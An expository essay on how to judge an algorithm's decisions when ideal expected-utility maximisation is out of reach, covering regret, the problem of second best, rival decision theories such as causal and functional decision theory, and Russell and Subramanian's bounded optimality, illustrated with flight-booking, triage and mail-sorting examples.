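# What counts as a good decision for an algorithm, and who should set the standard

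## Decisions, outcomes and the ideal decision-maker

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a program) should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. Its textbook ideal is a decision-maker who works out the value of every available action and takes the best one. Computer programs now choose, or help people choose, which patient a doctor sees first and which borrower gets a loan. None of these programs meets the ideal in general, and faster hardware will not change that. So anyone who calls a program's decision good either is relying on another standard or needs to explain how the ideal applies to a program that falls short of it.

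Researchers in artificial intelligence have not agreed on a standard for good decisions. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, found no unified definition of a rational agent. "Rational" can mean choosing as a person would, getting the best result, or getting a good result as fast as possible.

### The parts of a decision problem

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) uses a definition of a decision problem from statistics and economics that applies to programs as well as people. An agent must choose an action, a, from a fixed set while the state of the world, θ, is uncertain. Before choosing, the agent sees a signal, v, which carries some information about the state. A joint probability distribution, π(v, θ), gives the probability of each combination of signal and state. A scoring rule,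 S(a, θ), assigns a number to each action in each state.

Take a traveller who can book a cheap flight or keep a dearer, reliable one. Booking saves 80 dollars. If the cheap flight leaves late, the traveller misses a connection, which costs 500. The scoring rule, in dollars, looks like this:

| | Flight leaves on time | Flight leaves late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +80 | −420 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

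The signal is a warning from a forecasting service. Suppose the records cover 1,700 similar flights, of which 100 left late. The service issued a warning before 80 of those 100 and before 320 of the 1,600 that left on time. Without a forecast, the traveller should put the chance of a late departure at 100 in 1,700, or about 6%, which is the prior. After a warning, the chance rises to 20%, because 80 of the 400 flights with warnings left late. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which in the same notation is q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′), where the sum runs over all possible states.

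The expected score of booking is now 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−420) = −20 dollars. Declining scores zero, so it is the best response, meaning the action a with the highest average S(a, θ), weighted by q. Under the 6% prior, the traveller should have booked, with an expected gain of about 50 dollars. The advice changes to declining once the chance of a late departure passes 16%, where 500 dollars times the probability equals the 80 dollars saved.

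When the scores express how much the agent values each result, the name for this weighted average is expected utility.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the traveller declines and the flight leaves on time, as it will four times in five. The traveller is then 80 dollars worse off than if they had booked. Declining was still the good decision, because someone who booked a hundred such flights would save 8,000 dollars but could expect to lose 10,000 to missed connections.

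Hullman and colleagues define a good decision as the choice with the highest expected score given the information available at the time. By this definition, a person who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. They found that researchers were careless about applying this standard. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the experiment.

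Decision analysts regard all this as elementary. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that "a decision is therefore a bet", and a bet should be judged by its stakes and odds. Other people find the point hard to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died, although the decision and the odds were the same. Across all the paired cases, ratings averaged 0.70 of a point higher when the outcome was good. The sample was small, but each student rated both versions of each story, so differences between students cannot explain the gap. In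 the wider set of experiments, most of the participants whom the researchers asked agreed that outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of a decision's quality, as Baron and Hershey allow. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a hint that the decision-maker ignored the odds. A run of similar decisions can also teach people what the odds are, which matters a good deal for algorithms because they face the same kind of choice thousands of times. One punctual flight is almost no evidence of whether a forecast of a 20% chance of delay was right. But if half of a thousand flights with that forecast leave late, the forecast was wrong, and so was any policy that relied on it.

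The useful evidence about a single choice is a record of what the decision-maker knew beforehand. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, recommends a decision journal for personal choices and a shared log for projects, arguing that scientific safeguards such as replication also concern the process more than the result.

### Ideal rationality, and what stands in its way

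Ideal rationality means always choosing the action with the highest expected utility given one's information, with no limit on computation. The usual defence of maximising expected utility, rather than, say, choosing the action with the least bad worst case, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out its three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Second, it treats no result as infinitely better than another. Third, if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't change that preference. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, even if it never calculates it.

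A phone can do the flight calculation, but choosing gets much harder when options can be combined and the value of each depends on the others. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Pineapple and sun-dried tomato are each delicious but terrible together, so a diner has to rate whole salads instead of rating each ingredient once and taking the good ones. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take 34 years to rate at one per second. Each additional ingredient doubles the number. A machine that rated a billion salads a second would need about a second for 30 ingredients and 13 days for 50.

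For many problems, nobody has found a method that avoids trying every possibility. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than checking every group of 300. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, but this question was still open in early December. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

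Settling for nearly the best does not always help either. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, finding even a slightly better approximation than one standard technique provides is "NP-hard" for a range of optimisation problems, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Stenseke concludes from results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible. The hardness results concern worst cases, and many everyday cases are easier. But the ideal requires the best action in every case, so the hard cases are enough to rule it out.

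The theory also assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they already believe. Leonard Savage, one of its founders, illustrated the problem in the 1960s with a bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the theory leaves no room for doubt about it, and a bettor who wants to comply has to compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) gives a similar example, in which a safe holds a valuable secret and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 is worth something, since it cuts the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. But the standard calculation puts the value at zero, because those digits give the agent no information about the secret itself. To fix this, the paper counts computation against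 the agent's utility and lets the agent treat as possible some states that mathematics rules out, such as one in which 91 is prime.

The traveller could get the probabilities from records of 1,700 flights. Knowing only that the forecaster is right 80% of the time, for late and punctual flights alike, would not be enough, because the chance of a late departure after a warning also depends on how often flights leave late. At an airport where 4% of flights leave late, a warning means a 14% chance of a late departure, and the traveller should book. At an airport where 30% leave late, the same warning means a 63% chance. Hullman and colleagues allow an agent to work from an estimate of π, for instance one drawn from a sample of past cases. A program trained on data does this, and its best response is only as good as the estimate.

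The scoring rule can fail too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition requires the agent to compare any two results, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this decisiveness "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". A traveller may have no settled view on whether missing half of a sister's wedding is worse than losing 500 dollars. Two travellers may also disagree about how bad a late departure is. If it costs one of them 300 dollars, that traveller should book on a 20% warning, even though the other should decline on the same warning.

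In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) grants that people typically make decisions without complete information, well-defined preferences or unlimited capacity, but she still defends the theory. She suggests that when people cannot agree on a utility function, an analyst can try several and compare what each implies. For the two travellers, the advice changes at a cost of 400 dollars, so they at least learn what they disagree about, although the method does not settle which figure to use.

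### A criterion is not a procedure

One reply to these obstacles is that the ideal should serve as a standard for judging decisions, not as a set of instructions for making them. Philosophers developed this reply to defend act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Critics objected that applying the theory to real situations leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. In the terms now common, a criterion defines what makes a decision good, and a procedure is the steps by which an agent reaches its decisions. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, describes a view on which people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, which may involve very little calculation.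 Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, would calculate explicitly only for large decisions and use simple maxims for everyday ones.

A bet from Halpern and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. An agent sees a number and can either say whether it is prime, winning $1,000 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or pass and take $1. Suppose the number is drawn at random from those below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), the agent has only pencil and paper, and the criterion is the highest expected payoff after subtracting the value of the agent's time.

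An agent that follows the criterion step by step finds out which answer is correct and gives it. To confirm by hand that a number is prime, the agent divides it by every prime up to its square root, which for a typical prime in this range takes more than 50,000 divisions. At ten seconds each, that is well over a hundred hours. Only about one number in 27 is prime, but averaged over all the bets, this still comes to more than five hours per bet. A rule of thumb that always answers "not prime" is right 26 times in 27, earns about 925 dollars per bet on average and takes no time. The careful method earns 75 dollars more per bet before counting the agent's time, but five hours of work is worth more than that at any ordinary wage, so the rule of thumb is better by the agent's own criterion.

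The result reverses if the agent has a computer, which can settle such a number almost instantly. The best procedure therefore depends on the machine as well as the criterion. Bounded optimality is based on this idea: an agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the best program that its machine could run. The distinction between criterion and procedure is of limited help to someone building a system, because even with a criterion for ranking procedures, finding the best one can be as hard as the original problem.

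### Three groups around one system

A hospital emergency department might use a program to sort patients as they arrive. The state is whether a patient will deteriorate within the hour. The signal is the pulse, temperature, age and complaint that the nurse enters. The program can send the patient straight to a bed or to the waiting room. Its scoring rule must weigh the harm of leaving a deteriorating patient to wait against the harm of giving a bed to someone who could have waited. If the first harm is 50 times as bad as the second, the program should give a bed to anyone whose risk is above about 2%. If it is 10 times as bad, the cut-off is about 9%, and many more people wait.

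Technical specialists, such as engineers and statisticians, build or evaluate the program. They know how it turns a pulse reading into a risk estimate and how much to trust that estimate. The triage nurses, the emergency doctors and the manager of the department are domain generalists. They know which patients tend to understate their pain and what happens in the corridor when too many people come through at once, though few could explain how the program works. The affected people are the patients, who have to wait and who are harmed when the program misses something. They may have their own views about the 50 and the 10.

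A commenter on Hullman's post described a program that sets the income limit for health-insurance subsidies. The commenter argued that even if the program picks the best limit, automation hides the fact that people made judgements when they chose the utility function, and makes it unclear who is responsible for those judgements.

The triage program raises two questions. The first is what counts as a good decision for it, given that the ideal is out of reach. The standard could be how close it comes to the ideal, whether it is the best program the hospital's computer could run, or whether its choices are good enough for an emergency department (satisficing). It could also be agreement with experienced nurses, or better results on average than the nurses get without it. The second question is who should choose the standard and set the numbers it uses: the people who built the program, the people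 who run the department, or the people in the waiting room.

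## Distance from the ideal as the standard

One way to judge a program that cannot reach the ideal is by how far its decisions fall short of it. Jessica Hullman defends decision theory on these grounds. She treats the ideal decision-maker as an upper bound, because nobody with the same information can expect a higher score. She argues that critics who object that people don't reason this way have mistaken a benchmark for a description of how people reason.

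The traveller's 1,700 flights illustrate the bound. An ideal traveller books the 1,300 flights that carry no warning, declines the other 400, and gains an average of 55.30 dollars a flight. Without forecasts, the best policy is to book every flight, which gains an average of 50.60. The forecasts are therefore worth at most 4.70 dollars a flight, and a traveller who consults them and averages 52 dollars gets less than a third of that. Hullman recommends comparisons like this one, in which the analyst takes information away from an ideal agent to measure the information's value.

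She also argues that the theory applies even when the decision problem is left unstated, because anyone who evaluates a decision assumes one. Suppose a hospital manager complains that the triage program assigns beds to too many patients. The manager must think either that its risk estimates are too high or that it puts too much weight on the harm of making a deteriorating patient wait, and writing the problem down shows which.

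Stating a model's assumptions makes them easier to criticise but no more accurate, and readers of Hullman's post disagreed about how much it helps when the data are poor. One had modelled salmon fisheries in British Columbia and was told the model was worthless because nobody could measure the fish populations. The modeller granted that the estimates were rough, but thought that managing the fishery without a model took even more guesswork. Another reader answered that a model built on very noisy data is hardly better than a vague guess, and that people easily become overconfident in it.

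Leaving the problem vague can also spoil the scoring. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, an earlier version of their paper on underspecified experiments, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) found that only 10 of 39 studies had given participants a well-defined problem, and that 25 of the 39 had judged answers by a different scoring rule from the one used to reward participants. Some measured plain accuracy, as if a perfect participant could get everything right. Accuracy can be very misleading in the flight records, where the ideal traveller makes what turns out to be the wrong choice on 340 of the 1,700 flights, and so is accurate 80% of the time. A traveller who ignores the forecasts and books every flight is accurate 94% of the time but earns less.

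### Measuring the shortfall

Regret is the expected score of the best response minus the expected score of the action the agent chose. For the traveller, booking after a warning has a regret of 20 dollars, and declining when there is no warning has a regret of about 72 dollars. Declining after a warning has no regret, even if the flight then leaves on time. Some researchers instead compare the choice with whatever turned out best, which would make the regret in that last case 80 dollars. Both versions rank the actions in the same order when averaged over the possible outcomes, but after a single flight the hindsight version penalises good decisions that turned out badly.

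Hullman and colleagues trace the shortfall to four sources. A traveller might start with the wrong idea of how often flights leave late, or misread the forecast. A traveller who gets both right might still combine them badly, for instance by assuming that a warning from a service that is right 80% of the time means an 80% chance of delay. And someone who correctly arrives at 20% might book anyway. The researchers had human participants in mind, but the same breakdown applies to a program and can help an engineer find the fault.

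Calculating regret, though, requires knowing the best achievable score, and for many computing problems nobody knows it. Engineers can sometimes prove a limit on that score without finding the best answer. For example, a delivery firm may be unable to find the shortest route through 200 addresses but still be able to prove that every route is at least 310 kilometres long. If its program finds a route of 320 kilometres, that route is at most about 3% longer than the shortest one. Without such a proof, nobody can say how far the program's answer falls short of the best one.

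### Whether coming closer is worth anything

Being nearly right isn't always useful. A safe with a 40-digit combination stays shut if one digit is wrong. If rationality worked like that, a machine that could not reach the ideal would gain nothing by getting closer to it.

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel (2019) considers credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, coherent credences that a coin will land heads and that it will land tails add up to 1. Staffel argues that less incoherent credences are generally more accurate and better guides to action, even for a thinker who never becomes fully coherent.

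In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek illustrates the idea with an agent whose credence is 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The agent considers 20 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, and likewise for tails. A bookmaker can buy both bets from the agent for 40 cents and collect a dollar however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The table shows what happens as the agent raises both credences together. The last column adds up the squared gaps between the credences and the truth, so lower is better.

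| Credence in heads and in tails | Certain loss on the two bets | Squared error, however the coin lands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 cents | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 40 cents | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 20 cents | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.50 |

The agent benefits at every step, even if it is still incoherent afterward. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) proved more generally that, for suitable measures of accuracy and incoherence, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy.

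Konek accepts the strategy but objects to measuring how well credences guide action by the size of the certain loss. Suppose the agent knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. The agent must choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and an option that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If it goes by its credence of 0.2 in heads, it takes the second, which is worth 4.6 on average against 3.8 for the first. It switches to the first if that credence rises above one third, so moving to credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails removes the certain loss but makes this decision worse.

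To fix this, Konek proposes moving credences towards the known chances, 0.2 and 0.8, and measuring usefulness by how far the recommended actions fall short of the best ones, averaged over the bets the agent might face. For a single proposition and its negation, he proves that some small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and guidance, provided the two measures are similar enough. The guarantee can fail for some pairs of standard measures because they are too different. Staffel had warned that her theory evaluates credences and does not tell a particular thinker how to revise them.

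Coherence is also only a small part of what users want from a program. As Konek points out, a conspiracy theorist can be as coherent as an excellent forecaster. A program that gives every patient a 1% chance of deteriorating and a 99% chance of not deteriorating is coherent but useless for triage.

### The problem of second best

A more general objection comes from economics. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an agent cannot meet one of the conditions for the best result, meeting all the others may no longer be the best it can do.

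Suppose a booking program makes two mistakes about flights with warnings. It puts the risk of a late departure at 10% when the true figure is 20%, and the cost of a missed connection at 1,000 dollars when the true cost is 500. It calculates an expected loss from lateness of 100 dollars (10% of 1,000), which is correct because 20% of 500 is also 100. That is more than the 80 dollars saved, so the program correctly decides not to book. Then an engineer corrects the cost but not the risk. The program now calculates an expected loss of only 50 dollars, so it books, and the traveller is 20 dollars worse off on average. Correcting one of the two mistakes has made the decision worse. If the engineer had corrected the risk first, the program would have calculated an expected loss of 200 dollars and still decided not to book.

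Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, explains that this danger arises when the effect of one variable depends on another, as petrol is useful only to someone with a car. In the booking program, the cost of a late departure matters in proportion to its probability, so a mistake in one can cancel a mistake in the other. Daoust also separates two meanings of "close to the ideal". An agent can have nearly the ideal settings, or it can get nearly the ideal amount of value. The program with two mistakes has worse settings than the program with one, but its regret is zero.

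So the objection refutes the assumption that better settings always bring better decisions, but regret is still a usable measure. Still, a developer would be unwise to leave the two mistakes uncorrected because they happen to cancel, since regret on one decision problem is a poor guide to regret on another. Suppose the traveller uses the same risk estimate to decide whether to pay 15 dollars for insurance that pays 100 dollars if the flight leaves late. The insurance is worth 20 dollars on average, but the program calculates its value as 10 dollars and turns it down.

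Staffel's work supports the reply that some routes towards the ideal are safe even if others are not. De Bona and Staffel's guarantee covers particular directions of change, in which the agent adjusts its credences together. The booking program also has a safe route. If the engineer corrects both mistakes in equal steps, the program passes through a 15% risk and a cost of 750 dollars, which gives an expected loss of 112.50 dollars, and it does not book at any point along the way.

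This reply is weaker for the booking program than for the coin. The engineer has to know about both mistakes to correct them together, whereas the agent with the coin can find its nearest coherent credences without knowing anything about the coin. A program that gives lateness a 10% chance and punctuality a 90% chance is already coherent, so the theorem doesn't show how to improve it.

According to Daoust, Staffel also allows that second-best problems can arise when an ideal has several sources that do not always agree. Daoust uses Staffel's framework to build an example in which coming as close as possible to the ideal overall means giving up a part of it that could have been met. Anna's credences in B and not-B should add up to 1. Her credences in A and B, which are independent, should multiply to 0.5, the known chance that both are true. Her distance from the ideal is the sum of the two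 squared errors. Daoust then imposes an artificial constraint that rules out a distance of zero. The smallest distance Anna can now reach is 0.0198, which requires her credences in B and not-B to add up to about 0.94. If she kept that sum at exactly 1, her distance would be about 0.0245.

### Which ideal?

Measuring distance from the ideal also requires agreement on what the ideal is, and decision theorists disagree about what "expected utility" means when someone can predict the agent's choice. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) describes the standard example, Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes when the agent chooses.

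Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. The value of an action a is U(a) = Σ C(k) u(a, k), where k ranges over the ways the world might be (here, whether the closed box is full), C is the agent's probability and u is the utility. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one, whatever probability the agent gives to the closed box being full. Evidential decision theory also treats the action as evidence about k, so it replaces C(k) with C(k | a), the probability of k given that the agent chooses a. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth 990,000 dollars and taking both is worth 11,000.

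Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of a person who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42. The calculator does not cause the prediction, but both depend on addition. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts by running the agent's algorithm, then under this theory the agent should take one box. Software is more likely than a person to face such a predictor, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance.

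Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued online about whether this dispute matters to people who build AI. His opponent was Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on the theory. Garfinkel said that philosophers mostly want to know what makes a decision rational, while AI safety researchers want to know what algorithm it would be rational to build. He leaned towards causal decision theory but did not think anyone should build an AI that always follows it. Causal decision theory itself favours building a different algorithm if that algorithm would have better effects.

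Bensinger replied that what makes a decision good is the same question for an AI as for a brain. People and calculators add in different ways, but the rules of arithmetic are the same for both. Garfinkel agreed. He had meant to distinguish a criterion from a procedure, and that distinction applies to both people and machines.

Their remaining disagreement was about what a criterion should be like. Bensinger objected to causal decision theory because, by the theory's own standard, its followers would do better to replace it. Garfinkel agreed that this was a flaw, but he thought rival theories had a worse one, because following them sometimes means doing something that will definitely make things worse.

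One example is Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death if they take it. The right box is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the person and put the bomb on the left only if the simulation took the right box. She left a note explaining that she had predicted the person would take the right box. Under functional decision theory, the person should take the left box despite the bomb, because an algorithm that chooses left would almost certainly have led the predictor to leave the bomb out. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell an agent who is certain of the results to take the action with the best result.

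Abram Demski, who replied to MacAskill, would judge the choice by the odds before the predictor acts. An agent disposed to take the left box saves 100 dollars in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Bensinger sided with Demski in the exchange with Garfinkel. All of them can accept the same numbers and still disagree, because MacAskill evaluates an act by someone who can see the bomb, while Demski evaluates a policy the agent brings to the situation.

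A developer chooses a policy before knowing which cases will come up, so Demski's way of scoring seems the natural one for software. But this doesn't mean the developer should install functional decision theory. MacAskill argues that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. In a world where followers of functional decision theory were burned at the stake, a parent would hope that their child followed something else. He expects the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be "far messier" than any of the three theories and depend on the machine's computing resources.

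MacAskill also doubts that the theory gives definite advice. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever the ordinary one shows a minus. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm if it means "positive" there. MacAskill sees no further fact that settles whether the algorithms are the same, and an agent that must reason about every copy of its algorithm needs such a fact.

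Academic philosophers have mostly not taken up functional decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had asked for major revisions, and the journal then rejected the paper. The argument continued in 2026, when *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* attacked the theory and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tried to recast it as a theory about commitments.

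Causal decision theory also has problems. In one of Spencer's cases, an agent can take an envelope holding 40 dollars or one of two closed boxes that hold 100 dollars between them. If a hostile predictor expects the agent to take one box, she puts all 100 in the other. If she expects the agent to take the envelope, she puts 50 in each box. Whatever the agent believes, the expected values of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one is worth 50 or more, and causal decision theory favours it over the envelope. Yet an agent who takes a box will almost certainly find it empty. Spencer concludes that no single quantity is right to maximise in every case, and thinks it very unlikely that one quantity could serve both ideal and non-ideal agents.

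The choice of ideal matters little for the flight or the triage program. An aircraft's departure time doesn't depend on anyone's prediction of what the traveller will do, and the theories agree in cases like that. The choice matters for programs that deal with copies of themselves or with people who can predict them.

### What avoiding sure losses leaves open

Even where the theories agree, the ideal may not pick out one best action. A common argument for the ideal is that agents who violate it can make a set of choices that is certain to leave them worse off, like the agent who sold both bets on the coin. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply in *Winning isn't enough* that this argument shows only that an agent should behave as if it had some prior and some utility function. It doesn't show which prior, or that the agent must calculate with one.

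Suppose the traveller has few records and will say only that the chance of a late departure is between 10% and 25%. Booking is better below 16% and worse above it, so the range rules out neither choice. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a rule for such cases that identifies the permissible plans and lets the agent choose among them on other grounds, such as which has the least bad worst case. An agent that follows the rule is still safe from sure losses.

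Regret has the same problem, because the best response depends on the prior. If the chance of lateness is 12%, booking gains 20 dollars on average and has no regret, but if the chance is 22%, it has a regret of 30 dollars. Two coherent analysts with different priors can therefore disagree about which of two programs is closer to the ideal.

Mathematicians have proved that the average regret of some learning algorithms, measured against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero over many trials. DiGiovanni and Clifton object to relying on such results, because the proofs assume that the agent can see how its choices turned out and can always try again. A good record also counts as evidence only if whatever produced the past successes still operates. They conclude that beliefs must rest partly on principles that no record of success can justify, such as a preference for simpler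 hypotheses, and they would suspend judgement where those principles give no answer.

Their main concern is decisions about the very long-term future, for which nobody has a track record. A triage program's risk estimates are much easier to check, because the program assesses thousands of patients and the hospital soon learns which of those it sent to the waiting room deteriorated. A program that advises the same hospital on whether to evacuate before a flood may be used only once in twenty years, and its regret will depend heavily on a prior that the hospital has little chance to check.

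## The best program the machine could run

A program can fall far short of the ideal and still be the best one its computer could run. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that engineers should aim for the best program the machine allows. An engineer chooses the program, and the program produces the machine's actions, so it makes little sense to fault a program for missing a standard that no program on the same machine could meet.

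### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian arrived at this proposal after rejecting three others.

Perfect rationality, the familiar ideal, here means taking the best action at every moment. No agent achieves this outside trivial settings, because working out expected utilities takes time. A perfectly rational triage program, for example, would have to assign a patient to a bed or the waiting room the instant the nurse entered the last reading.

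A calculatively rational program eventually returns the action that was best when it started thinking. Much AI research before 1995 aimed at this. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would qualify, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move and so lose on time.

Metalevel rationality requires an agent to carry out, for each decision, the computations that lead to the best result after accounting for the resources they use. The statistician I. J. Good called it type II rationality and defined it in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Finding the best computations also takes computation, and is often harder than solving the original problem. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for controlling a chess program's search, but it was far from optimal. A designer can justify using such a rule because it may do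 well over all the positions the program will encounter, even though an agent that must find the best deliberation for each move cannot.

Bounded optimality therefore applies to the program. Let M be the machine, L the finite set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that the program will face environment E. V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when program l runs on M in E, including whatever happens while it is still thinking. The boundedly optimal program is the l in L that maximises

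Σ p(E) V(l, M, E),

where the sum runs over all the environments in a stated set. The formula for perfect rationality is almost the same, but there the maximum is over every conceivable way of responding to observations, including responses that M could never compute in time.

Because L is finite, a best program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet identify which.

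This way of judging programs also avoids Lipsey and Lancaster's problem of second best. It compares whole programs by their scores, so a program gets no credit for resembling the ideal in some parts.

### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian's main application is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. They illustrate the calculation with three procedures, which we can picture as three ways of reading a postcode. The quality of each procedure is then the probability that it sends the letter to the right bin. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. When it does, the machine uses the best result it has finished, or scores zero if it has none.

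| Procedure | Quality | Running time | Chance of finishing | Value if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 30% | 0.21 |

The machine can also run the procedures one after another. If it runs all three from quickest to slowest, it has the quick result after 2 seconds and the medium result after 7. The slow procedure would need until 14 seconds, so it never finishes before the deadline. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, and later than that 30% of the time, so the sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium procedure alone is worth the same, and no other combination is worth more. Several programs are therefore boundedly optimal here, and none of them benefits from the most accurate procedure.

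If the machine knows the deadline, the best program is instead a single procedure, the most accurate one that can finish in time: the slow one if there are 8 seconds, the medium one if there are 6, and the quick one if there are 3. If the deadlines varied as much as before but the machine knew each one in advance, its average score would rise from 0.25 to 0.37. A single procedure is also best when every second costs a fixed amount, as when a customer keeps a taxi waiting. The machine should then run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its time.

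Sequences of procedures gain more over a single procedure when deadlines are unpredictable and the machine has more procedures to choose from. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored roughly 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable, because a quick answer early in the sequence protects against an early deadline.

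### Allowing for a faster machine

If the sorting machine ran twice as fast, the slow procedure alone would be worth about 0.46 and the medium one about 0.38, so the medium procedure alone would no longer be optimal. A proof that a program is boundedly optimal may not apply after a hardware upgrade. Russell and Subramanian worried that the strict definition would allow few general results.

Asymptotic bounded optimality is a solution borrowed from the theory of algorithms, where researchers study how running time grows with the size of the problem and ignore constant-factor improvements. A program l is asymptotically boundedly optimal if, for some fixed number k, its worst-case score on a machine k times as fast as the original machine M is at least as good as any rival's on M, for all environments above some level of complexity. In symbols, V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n) for every rival l′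 and every complexity n above some threshold, where V\* is the lowest score in any environment of complexity n.

Under this looser definition, one program can work for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures, the machine does nothing for the 1-second deadline, then runs quick, quick again, and slow. On a machine four times as fast, these runs finish after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. Against the random deadline, this program is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine and 0.58 for the best program on the faster one. The designer gives up a little performance but doesn't need to know when deadlines are likely to fall.

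The drawback is that k can be any fixed number. Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous", but even when k is four, the looser property is of little use to a hospital that has to sort patients on the computer it already owns. It is better suited to comparing designs than to judging a particular installation.

### Finding the best program

Knowing that a best program exists does not help anyone find it. The search can be hard even when the only choice is how to order ready-made procedures. Russell and Subramanian report John Binder's result that, when deadlines follow an arbitrary probability distribution, any method of finding the best sequence may have to look up exponentially many deadline probabilities. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein considers bounded optimality difficult to achieve in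 practice. He thinks metareasoning, in which a program decides as it runs how to spend its computing time, is more promising.

Some cognitive scientists suppose that evolution has already done the searching on behalf of human minds. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the search problem they assign to evolution is also intractable, so their assumption only moves the difficulty.

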